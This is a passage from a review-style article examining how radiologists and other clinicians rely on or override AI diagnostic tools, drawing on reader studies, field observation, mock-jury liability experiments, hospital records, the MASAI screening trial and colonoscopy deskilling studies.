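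*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials outside radiology that compared doctors using a language model with the model alone. In the first (2024), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In the second (2025), doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In the third (2026), doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. None of the trials showed that doctors with AI reliably outperform the AI alone. If doctors with AI are as accurate as the AI alone, they must be replacing its correct answers with wrong ones about as often as they correct its errors.

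Advice can also depend on the reader's own mistakes. AuntMinnie describes an experiment in which 12 readers wrote down their findings on 40 brain MRI scans, and GPT-4.1 suggested diagnoses from those descriptions. The accuracy of the suggestions closely followed the quality of the descriptions. If a reader overlooks a lesion, the advice doesn't take it into account, so the readers who most need help get the worst advice. Treating the model's agreement as an independent second opinion is signal dependence neglect, because the model's suggestions are based only on the reader's description.

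### Citations

Some systems support their answers with passages from textbooks and guidelines. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of one such system, CORA, which ran on Meta's Llama-4 Scout. Each of the 46 participating physicians in dermatology answered 16 written questions, then saw CORA's answers and sources. The physicians judged whether each source supported the answer and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

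Because the physicians answered first, the researchers could calculate Schemmer's two rates. Physicians switched to CORA's answer in 64.3 percent of the cases where they were wrong and CORA was right, and kept their own answer in 64.6 percent of the cases where they were right and CORA was wrong. Both rates depended heavily on how the physicians judged the sources.

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
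|---|---|---|
| Switched to CORA's right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Checking the sources was sensible. On the 192 questions rated by three physicians, a majority of the three found support for about 85 percent of CORA's right answers and 46 percent of its wrong ones. Apparent support was therefore nearly twice as likely when the answer was right, a likelihood ratio of 1.9. The physicians seem to have treated apparent support as much stronger evidence than this, since they gave up 15 of 23 right answers when a source appeared to back a wrong one.

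Citations were associated with better acceptance of right answers and worse rejection of wrong ones, but the study can't show that they caused either, because every physician saw them and there was no comparison group without citations. Physicians who already found CORA's answer persuasive may also have judged its sources more generously, even though the researchers asked them to keep the two judgments separate.

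### Drafted reports

Evaluations of AI-drafted radiology reports have mostly measured the quality of the drafts or of the finished reports. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* covers an evaluation by Hwang and colleagues, in which radiologists judged whether AI-written chest X-ray reports were acceptable. Such judgments measure agreement with a report, but not whether a radiologist who starts from the draft would catch its mistakes.

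Aidoc released a larger evaluation of its own drafting tool, First Read, on November 30, 2026. The evaluation covers more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). Independent subspecialist radiologists reviewed the cases without knowing which reports had started from an AI draft. Yesil writes in *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors* (2026) that radiologists made significantly fewer major errors when they used the tool.

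Blinding the reviewers is a strength, since someone who knew which reports involved AI might judge them differently. But the total number of errors can fall even when the drafts cause new ones. Suppose radiologists working alone make 30 major errors in 1,000 reports. With drafts, they avoid 15 of these but copy five new ones, for a total of 20. Reviewers would correctly record a one-third fall in errors, but five patients would have an error in their report that the radiologist would not have made alone.

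To find those five, reviewers would have to compare each final report with its draft and with a reading the radiologist made without the draft. The company's result is evidence that drafts can improve finished reports. A hospital can't tell from it whether radiologists reject the incorrect sentences in a draft, or whether the drafts are right often enough to make up for the errors radiologists leave in.

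## Workplace studies and mock-jury experiments

Radiologists in a reader study have no other patients waiting and can't be sued for a wrong answer. At work, time pressure or the risk of a lawsuit could change what they do when an AI result conflicts with their own reading.

### Three departments in one hospital

For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina observed 40 radiologists at a large US teaching hospital for ten months from January 2019. They watched more than 1,000 diagnoses, some made with AI and some without, and carried out 33 interviews.

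| Department | Task | What the AI displayed | Usual response when it disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | Find lung nodules on CT | A circle around each suspected nodule | Examined the spot closely, then accepted or overruled the AI |
| Breast | Find cancer on mammograms | A shape on each suspicious area | Glanced at the spot and dismissed the result |
| Pediatric | Judge bone age from a hand X-ray | An age in years and months | Looked at the same image again and kept their own answer |

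All three tools used neural networks, had performed about as well as radiologists in published tests, and provided no explanation for their results. In every department, the radiologists formed their own opinion before opening the AI's result, and the two differed in most of the observed cases.

When the chest radiologists disagreed with the AI, they zoomed in on the marked spot, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and compared earlier scans. Scrolling helps distinguish a blood vessel, which continues from slice to slice, from a nodule, which ends abruptly. One radiologist checked three unexpected marks this way, rejected one and added the other two to his findings. Another recognised two marks as normal parts of the bones around the chest. These checks gave the radiologists evidence for deciding whether the AI's result was right, although they didn't show how the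 AI had reached it.

These checks took extra time on case after case, which Lebovitz and colleagues describe but do not measure. The chest radiologists thought the checks were worth the time. When the AI failed to load one afternoon, one of them put the scan aside to wait for it. The radiologists in the other two departments also spent extra time on the AI, even on simple cases, although they rarely used its results.

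Each breast radiologist read more than 100 patients' images a day and spent less than three minutes on each. The AI often marked areas they had already judged normal, and after years of this they dismissed most marks quickly. Most of those dismissals were probably right, since few women in screening have cancer, but the radiologists would also have dismissed the few marks that did show cancer.

The radiologists also gave little weight to the absence of an AI mark. In one case, a radiologist called a woman back for more images because of an area the AI had not marked, and a colleague judged the new images benign. Trusting the AI might have spared her the second visit, although nobody knew her long-term outcome.

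The pediatric radiologists had welcomed their tool but had little to check it against. They compared a single X-ray with textbook images spaced one year apart, whereas the AI gave answers such as "11 years 8 months". One radiologist estimated a boy's bone age at between 8 and 9, saw that the AI's estimate was closer to 10, and looked again at the same X-ray and textbook. She found nothing new in them, so she kept her answer. The software could have produced a map of the areas that influenced its result, but the hospital had not installed that feature.

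Neither attitudes to AI nor seniority seems to explain the difference, because radiologists in all three departments were positive about new technology, and senior and junior radiologists used the tools similarly. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three other factors: whether the AI reduced the radiologists' uncertainty, how much time they had, and how much other evidence they could consult. Observing three departments can't separate these factors. For example, the chest radiologists had many CT slices to search and also believed that the AI detected things they missed.

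The field study had no reference standard, so it can't show how often anyone relied on the AI too much or too little. The chest radiologists used the AI more thoughtfully, but they may still have adopted some of its errors. Many were explaining their reasoning aloud to trainees, which may have made them more careful than they would have been alone.

### Time pressure

Workload seems to have made the breast radiologists dismiss the AI, but a hurried reader could also accept its results to save time. The closest experiment on this comes from pathology. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 trained experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, with and without AI advice.

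The AI improved the experts' performance overall, but wrong advice also led them to abandon correct estimates at a rate of 7 percent. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make the experts follow wrong advice more closely, which increased their errors. For example, if the true share of tumour cells were 40 percent and the AI estimated 70, an expert with enough time might move from 40 to 50, and a hurried one from 40 to 65. Each would have made one reversal, but the hurried expert's error would be 25 points instead of 10.

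*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a later paper on the same questions, also found that time pressure did not change the frequency of reversals, which it says may be partly due to how the researchers simulated the pressure. Time pressure clearly reduced participants' performance when they worked without AI, and reduced it less when they had AI. The AI may therefore help hurried readers most when it is right and harm them most when it is wrong. The experiment's task, estimating a percentage, is quite different from deciding whether a mammogram shows cancer, and its time limit does not closely reproduce the strain of a long shift.

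Recent evidence on radiologists' workload is mostly self-reported. Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026), in *From resistance to reliance*, interviewed 18 radiologists at hospitals in Amsterdam and Zurich, all of whom had worked with AI. All 18 said that the time a tool took or saved would affect whether they used it. Two said they wouldn't use even a very accurate tool if it slowed them down much, while three said they would give up some time if patients benefited. Seven worried that radiologists would come to depend on AI, particularly under time pressure or when screening mostly normal exams, though they usually described this as a future risk.

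*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely for a national US practice. Their tool, Avicenna.ai's CINA version 1.0, marks suspected bleeding inside the skull on head CT scans.

| Statement | Radiologists who agreed (of 65) |
|---|---|
| I trust the AI when it agrees with my reading | 33 (50.8%) |
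| I trust the AI when it conflicts with my first impression | 2 (3.1%) |
| The AI has reduced my reading time per scan | 7 (10.8%) |
| Time spent on false alarms outweighs the benefits | 22 (33.8%) |
| Frequent false alarms make me second-guess my decisions | 20 (30.8%) |
| I look less thoroughly after a negative AI result | 4 (6.2%) |
| I feel legally vulnerable if I override the AI | 21 (32.3%) |

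If a radiologist trusts an AI only when it agrees with them, it can boost their confidence but can't correct their mistakes. But these answers may not match what the radiologists do. Few people would notice, let alone admit, that they look less carefully after a negative result. The experienced UK screening readers found far fewer of the cancers that their AI missed when they used it than when they read without it, and a survey would probably not have revealed that.

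At least 19 of the 21 radiologists who felt legally vulnerable did not say they trusted the AI when it disagreed with them. If these radiologists deferred to it, they would probably be protecting themselves rather than changing their minds.

### What mock jurors decided

Fear of lawsuits was common among radiologists before AI. *Radiologist burnout* (2026), a review, cites a survey of breast imaging specialists in which more than 52 percent named it as a source of stress. According to the review, some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently with the images. If a radiologist dismisses an AI mark and the patient turns out to have cancer, a lawyer could show the mark to a jury.

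Michael Bernstein, who led the chest X-ray experiment with invented AI results, and his colleagues also tested how jurors might respond. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the study, which appeared in *NEJM AI* that June. More than 1,300 lay people read about radiologists on trial for missing an abnormality. In one case a stroke patient had bleeding in the brain, and in the other a patient died after delayed treatment for a chest abnormality.

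The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One didn't mention AI. In the others, the AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned the AI's error rate. The table gives verdicts in the brain-bleed case. The exact figure for when the AI correctly flagged the bleed comes from *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), an Axios article on the same experiment.

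| What participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | About 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

Compared with when nobody mentioned AI, the radiologist was about 17 percentage points more likely to lose the case if the AI had found the bleed, and about 6 points less likely if the AI had missed it too. The 6-point difference could easily be chance, because each version had at most about 270 participants. In the chest case, which Bettelheim describes as a missed lung cancer, 78.7 percent sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer, more than when it had missed it.

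Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI is always right, and that learning its error rate makes them more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it. According to Bettelheim, fewer participants ruled against the radiologist when they had data on the AI's errors.

Jurors have good reason to want those data. A lawsuit begins with a harmed patient, so the jury hears about one flag that was right and none of the false flags that the radiologist correctly dismissed. Most flags in screening are false, so dismissing one after a careful look is usually correct, even though it looks reckless in the case that reaches court.

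### Judgments by other doctors

Legal scholars had expected the opposite danger, that doctors would be liable for following unusual AI advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this with 2,000 US adults. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

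Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who was harmed by her chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and her doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table shows the average rating when the doctor accepted the advice minus the average when the doctor rejected it.

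| Participants | AI recommended the standard dose | AI recommended a nonstandard dose |
|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US adults | +0.71 | +0.13 |
| 248 German physicians | +0.72 | +0.28 |
| 1,358 German adults | +0.51 | −0.14 |

All three groups judged a doctor who rejected the AI's standard advice to be less reasonable than one who accepted it. The German physicians' judgments were similar to those of the US adults, so lay jurors may not be the only people who judge doctors more harshly for overruling an AI.

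But a doctor who rejected the standard dose went against both the AI and normal practice, so the first column can't isolate the effect of the AI. In the second column, following the AI meant going against normal practice, and none of the three differences was significant. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that people give a doctor credit for following either the AI or normal practice.

It is unclear which column resembles a radiologist's decision about a flag. If jurors think a careful radiologist always orders another test after a flag, they would see dismissing one as going against both the AI and normal practice. If they think radiologists routinely dismiss false flags, they may judge the dismissal less harshly.

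### How liability could change a recommendation

A radiologist can weigh the AI's result correctly and still follow it for legal reasons. Without legal fear, the radiologist would recommend follow-up once the probability of disease reached one in three. Agarwal and colleagues estimated this threshold, which treats a missed disease as twice as harmful as a false alarm.

Fear of a lawsuit adds a personal cost to each missed disease. Suppose an unneeded follow-up counts as 1 and the medical harm of a miss as 2. Losing a lawsuit counts as 4, after allowing for the chance that a miss leads to a lawsuit at all. The threshold is then:

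threshold = 1 / (1 + 2 + 4 × chance of losing)

In the next table, the chance of losing the case comes from the brain-bleed verdicts. The other numbers are invented, apart from the two-to-one ratio of medical harms.

| Situation | Radiologist recommends follow-up above |
|---|---|
| No fear of a lawsuit | 33% |
| No AI | 19% |
| AI result negative | 20% |
| AI flagged the patient | 17% |
| AI flagged the patient, and the record of the flag doubles the chance of a lawsuit | 11% |

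Suppose a radiologist examines a flagged spot and correctly puts the chance of disease at 15 percent. If only medical harms count, the patient is better off without follow-up. The radiologist would recommend it only in the last of the five situations. An AI flag could therefore change the recommendation without changing the radiologist's estimate.

In this example, most of the drop from 33 percent comes from the ordinary fear of missing a disease, which exists without AI. The verdict shares lower the threshold by only another two or three percentage points. The AI has a much larger effect if a stored flag makes a lawsuit more likely. The mock-jury experiment couldn't test whether it does, because every case in it had already reached court. The starting threshold of 33 percent may already include some fear of lawsuits, since Agarwal and colleagues inferred it from what radiologists recommended.

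Researchers who recorded only recommendations would count this radiologist as over-relying on the AI whenever the flag was wrong. They would also need to ask for a probability to see that the radiologist had not believed the flag. Bettelheim reports that Bernstein is concerned about this kind of defensive medicine, in which extra scans raise costs and make patients anxious.

The same incentive gives radiologists little reason to accept a negative AI result. Jurors were only slightly easier on a radiologist when the AI had also missed the bleed, and the threshold in the example barely moves. Fear of liability might help explain why radiologists follow false alarms, but it poorly explains why the UK screening readers missed more cancers when the AI left them unmarked.

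### Whether radiologists act on the incentive

Mock verdicts show what people say they would decide as jurors, but they do not show how radiologists act. The participants read short descriptions, whereas US jurors hear experts from both sides. Bettelheim writes that there are few legal precedents for AI in radiology.

The evidence on radiologists' own behaviour is limited and mixed. In Bernstein's chest X-ray experiment, radiologists ordered slightly fewer unneeded scans when they believed nobody would keep the AI's result. But the breast radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed dismissed AI marks every day, even though they also worked under US malpractice law. One chest radiologist in the same hospital said legal and professional responsibility was a reason to be cautious about the AI, asking how anyone could trust a machine so much when "you're still responsible".

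Some radiologists in the teleradiology survey objected to results that arrived after they had signed the report. One wrote that the AI "could potentially 'frame' me". A late flag can't influence the original reading, but it could be used as evidence that the radiologist missed something. Del Gaizo and colleagues counted five comments about legal risk, so this worry was far from universal, even among routine users of the tool.

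In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Bettelheim reports that Bernstein and his colleagues have also found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce a doctor's malpractice risk, but asks whether doctors have time to do it. The chest radiologists found the time, but a breast radiologist with less than three minutes per patient would have to spend less time on another patient.

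## Records from hospitals and screening programmes

Hospital records cover hundreds of radiologists for years, whereas researchers who watch radiologists at work can follow only a few for a few months. Every diagnosis in the records also affected a patient. But the records usually contain only the final diagnosis, not what the radiologist thought before seeing the AI's result or whether the diagnosis was right.

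### Lung clots in one hospital system

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (January 2026) studied a large US academic health system that introduced an AI tool at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022. The tool looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. The records cover 117,063 CT scans that 389 radiologists read between 2012 and 2024. Of these radiologists, 169 read the 53,880 scans that have an AI result.

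The product, which the researchers do not name, is an FDA-cleared neural network that its developer trained on more than 15,000 scans. When it detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the worklist and shows an orange alert with a preview of the key slice, overlaid with a heat map. Otherwise the radiologist sees only a grey indicator.

| Share of scans | Radiologist diagnosed a clot | Radiologist diagnosed no clot |
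|---|---|---|
| **AI detected a clot** | 8.92% | 1.74% |
| **AI detected no clot** | 1.57% | 87.77% |

The average radiologist agreed with 84 percent of the AI's positive results and 97 percent of its negative ones. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily. However, the same gap appears in how often the AI agreed with the radiologists, although it had no access to their diagnoses. It detected a clot in 85 percent of the scans where they diagnosed one, and no clot in 98 percent of the others.

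The gap exists because clots are uncommon. Radiologists disagreed with a positive AI result on 1.7 percent of scans and with a negative one on 1.6 percent, but positive results were much rarer, so the disagreements made up a larger share of them. The figures of 84 and 97 percent therefore don't show which kind of result radiologists trust more.

The records don't show how much radiologists relied on the AI. In 98 percent of cases, radiologists had opened the scan before the alert arrived, and they would surely have found many of the clots without it.

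### Why rejections fell

In the first year, radiologists rejected nearly 30 percent of the AI's positive results. By the second year they rejected about 12 percent, and the share then stayed roughly stable. Throughout, they diagnosed a clot in only 2 to 3 percent of the scans that the AI had classified as negative.

The radiologists may have learned from later test results that the AI's flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking the flags carefully, which would be growing automation bias. The table shows how either change could produce the same fall in rejections. It assumes 100 flags a year, 85 of them right and 15 wrong.

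| | Flags rejected | Right flags rejected | Wrong flags accepted | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 30 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Second year, after learning | 12 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Second year, with less checking | 12 | 10 | 13 | 23 |

In this example, errors fall by four-fifths if the radiologists learned and rise by half if they checked less. The hospital's records would be the same in both cases because they contain only the first column.

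Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that hospitals may have encouraged radiologists to agree with the AI to avoid missed diagnoses and lawsuits. The developer also integrated the alerts more closely with the worklist and image viewer during these years. A shift toward emergency patients is less likely to explain the fall in rejections, because the fall was similar among emergency scans alone.

If radiologists had simply begun accepting AI flags that they would once have rejected, the share of scans with a clot diagnosis should have risen by about two percentage points (18 percent of the roughly 11 percent of scans that the AI flagged). The researchers saw no discernible change, but the monthly share varied between 7 and 14 percent, so a two-point rise could be hard to see. A truly stable share would suggest that something else had changed, such as which scans the AI flagged.

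The share of patients who died within 30 days rose from 4.3 percent before the AI to 5.1 percent afterwards. The researchers describe mortality as roughly unchanged, although this rise is about five times its standard error. The later period included the COVID-19 pandemic and a higher share of emergency scans, so the rise is weak evidence about the AI's effect.

### What the follow-up scans add

Among 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI result, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found 1,375 who had a second scan within 30 days. The second scans may not reliably show who had been right about the first.

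| First scan | Second scan: both found a clot | Second scan: neither found a clot | Second scan: only the radiologist found a clot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI found a clot | 30.8% | 65.4% | 3.8% |
| Only the radiologist found a clot | 14.6% | 54.2% | 31.2% |

The percentages and the published test statistics imply that the first row describes 26 patients and the second row 48. In eight of the 26 cases where the radiologist had rejected the AI's flag, the radiologist and the AI both found a clot on the second scan. Some of those rejections may have been errors, but a new clot could also have formed between the scans.

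A clear second scan doesn't show that the first diagnosis was wrong, because clots can dissolve, especially with treatment. Even when the radiologist and the AI had both found a clot on the first scan, they both found one on the second scan only 36.1 percent of the time. We therefore can't treat the 54.2 percent as the share of cases in which the radiologist had wrongly overruled a negative AI result.

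The patients who returned were also unusual, because doctors had a reason to scan them again. To find out whether radiologists had learned or had stopped checking, a panel would have to reread the roughly 5,700 flagged scans, including the ones where the radiologist accepted the flag.

### Differences between the hospital's radiologists

Radiologists differed widely in how often they rejected the AI's positive results. The median radiologist rejected about 20 percent of them at first and none by the end. In each year, at least a quarter of the radiologists rejected none. One in 20 rejected about 65 percent or more in the first year, 30 percent or more by the second, and 50 percent or more by the fifth.

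The spread stayed wide for years, but the researchers ranked the radiologists afresh each year, so the same people may not have been at the extremes each time. Chance explains part of the spread. The median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans a month, which means about seven flags a year. If every radiologist had the same 16 percent chance of rejecting a flag, about 30 percent of those with seven flags would reject none in a given year, and about 9 percent would reject three or more. The researchers did not adjust the published percentiles for this noise, so the percentiles exaggerate the real differences between radiologists.

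Averages over groups of radiologists are less noisy.

| Radiologists | AI positives rejected | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Men (101) | 18.0% | 0.037 |
| Women (45) | 11.6% | |
| 0 to 5 years since medical school | 16.6% | 0.50 |
| 6 to 10 years | 12.8% | |
| 11 to 20 years | 14.9% | |
| 21 years or more | 19.4% | |
| Looked at 8% of alerts on average | 19.1% | 0.029 |
| Looked at 18% | 12.3% | |
| Looked at 26% | 9.1% | |
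| Looked at 45% | 19.2% | |

Override rates showed no clear pattern by experience, which also did not predict who gained from AI in the chest X-ray experiment. Women overrode the AI's positive results less often than men, but the difference is only modestly significant and the researchers tested several other characteristics, so it may be due to chance. Women may also have worked at different sites or read images from different kinds of patients. Nobody knows which positive results were correct, so the lower override rate could mean better judgment or more over-reliance.

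The last four rows group radiologists by how often they moved the cursor over an alert to see the AI's evidence. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that those who rarely looked were bypassing the AI, while those who looked most often were checking it and finding reasons to reject it. Disagreement could also lead radiologists to look, because one who sees no clot has more reason to check what the AI marked. The software recorded every look as lasting one minute, so the data don't show whether a radiologist glanced at the evidence or checked it carefully.

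### The MASAI screening trial

A randomised trial can show whether patients benefit from an AI tool even if nobody knows how each doctor responded to each result. One example is Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Half had AI-supported screening, and half had standard double reading by two radiologists.

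The AI, Transpara version 1.7, scored each exam from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read the exams that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. This arrangement reduced the reading workload by 44 percent.

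The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening exam that found nothing and before the next round, or within two years if there is no next round. The detection rates in the table come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and the other figures from the 2026 trial paper in *The Lancet*.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
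|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sánchez summarises an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which the detection rates were 6.1 and 5.1 cancers per 1,000. The difference was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.052), but the increase over the whole trial was larger.

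In the final results, the AI group had 82 interval cancers and the other group had 93. Lund University describes this as fewer missed cancers, but the difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.41). The researchers had set out to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20 percent worse on this measure, and they did, since the confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates (0.65 to 1.18) stays below 1.20.

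The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant (*p* = 0.031). Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) for the AI group, so finding more cancers at screening raises it even if interval cancers do not fall. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. So most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Finding them early may still help, since most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

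### Which errors the trial can reveal

Screening had a specificity of 98.5 percent in each group and gave nearly 800 healthy women in each a false alarm. In the AI group, 82 women had an interval cancer. The trial's outcomes don't show what part the AI played in any of these cases, so a better result for the programme doesn't mean that radiologists judged each AI result well.

| What happens at screening | How it appears in the outcomes |
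|---|---|
| The AI marks a cancer and the radiologist dismisses the mark | Interval cancer, if it comes to light in time |
| The AI misses a cancer that the radiologist would have found alone | Interval cancer, if it comes to light in time |
| Nobody could have seen the cancer on the mammogram | Interval cancer, if it comes to light in time |
| The AI marks healthy tissue and the radiologist follows it | False positive |
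| The radiologist flags healthy tissue without any mark from the AI | False positive |

The first row describes under-reliance and the second over-reliance, but both can result in an interval cancer. As with AI-drafted reports, overall results can improve even if the AI causes some new errors.

Most interval cancers are probably not reading errors. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the screening mammograms of 119 women from a Swiss programme who later had an interval cancer. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in 37 cases (31 percent) and none in the other 82, even though they were looking for them.

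*How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* examined Norwegian mammograms for 120 interval cancers to which an AI had given the top score. The AI had marked the right place in 93 of them. In 25 of those 93, radiologists judged in hindsight that the cancer may have been visible. A MASAI radiologist who dismissed a mark like one of those 25 would have made an error that the AI could have prevented. Counting such errors would require a record of every mark and the radiologist's response to it.

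MASAI also introduced AI marks and scores at the same time as it moved most exams from two readers to one, so its results can't isolate how the marks affected radiologists' judgment. In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists did not see the AI's results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how any exam above a set AI score went to a consensus discussion, even if both radiologists had passed it. The AI could not bias the first two readings, although it could still influence the discussion.

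Transpara has changed since the trial. In a retrospective Norwegian comparison, version 1.7 gave the top score to 87.1 percent of the cancers found at screening, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5 percent, so under MASAI's rule the newer version would leave fewer of these cancers to a single reader. But both versions gave the top score to only about 45 percent of interval cancers.

### Whether long use weakens unaided skill

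Doctors can notice that an AI is wrong only if they can read the image without it. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, an October 2026 review for ultrasound specialists, warns that trainees who learn only with AI may never learn to do this. It also reports that there is no direct evidence of skill loss in that profession.

The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches live video of the bowel for growths called polyps. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced Olympus's ENDO-AID, which marks suspected polyps on the screen, but used it only on some days. The researchers compared exams done without AI in the three months before ENDO-AID was introduced with exams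 done without AI in the three months after.

The adenoma detection rate is the share of exams in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a polyp that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4 percent of 795 exams to 22.4 percent of 648 (*p* = 0.0089). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex barely changed the result.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published objections. One is that the average number of adenomas per exam did not fall significantly. This objection is weak, because the number fell by about 20 percent, almost the same proportion as the detection rate, and the fall narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.071). The number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, did not fall at all, which is harder to explain if the doctors had lost skill, unless they mainly missed small growths.

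The doctors were also much busier in the second period. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of exams rose from 795 in the first three-month period to 1,382 in the second. Hurried doctors find fewer polyps, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, lists the missing inspection times and possible differences between the patients as important weaknesses of the study.

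The exams with AI switched on give another reason to doubt that a loss of unaided skill was the only change. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of them, also below the original 28.4 percent, though the difference was not significant after adjustment. If only unaided skill had declined, one might expect the AI to make up for it. A change in the patients or the workload would lower detection both with and without AI.

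Budzyń and colleagues point out that these figures could make an AI tool look better than it is. A trial that compared only exams done after the tool was introduced would show a rise from 22.4 to 25.3 percent, even though both rates were lower than the rate before then.

### Later colonoscopy studies

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 exams before, during and after a period of using Medtronic's GI Genius, version 2. The researchers counted exams in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study.

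| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither they nor the experienced doctors performed significantly better or worse after it was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio comparing those two periods was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish study's odds ratio of 0.69 lies outside that range, so a lasting loss that large seems unlikely in this group.

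However, the experienced Norwegian doctors had not found more polyps with the AI, so they may never have come to depend on it. The inexperienced doctors gained practice over roughly two years, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them also did fewer than 30 exams each in the last phase. The measure also excluded small polyps, which a less attentive doctor might be most likely to miss.

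Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain the difference from the Polish result. The Polish doctors still used AI on some days and worked without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A doctor used to AI assistance may search less attentively on days without it but recover after it is permanently withdrawn, which would suggest a temporary lapse in effort rather than a loss of skill.

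A Japanese study complicates this explanation. Kudo, Ide and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 patients at one hospital from 2021 to 2023, when half of its colonoscopy rooms had AI. As in Poland, exams with and without AI took place during the same period, but detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had found many adenomas before AI was introduced improved in exams without it. Three years of ordinary practice could have offset a loss of skill from using AI, so the study doesn't rule one out.

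Together, the three studies give little support for a large and lasting loss of skill, but a short-term drop in attention remains quite possible. Mori told Scientific American in 2026 that more studies are needed to confirm the phenomenon and that there is no established remedy.

Colonoscopy is also an imperfect guide to radiology, because the doctor has to steer the instrument as well as interpret the images. The lung-clot records don't include a comparison of readings with and without the AI after its introduction, so they can't show whether radiologists lost skill. A hospital could test this by switching its AI tool off on randomly chosen days and having a panel check the scans from those days. Ideally, it would also record how long each reading took.

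## How the definition of an AI error changes the results

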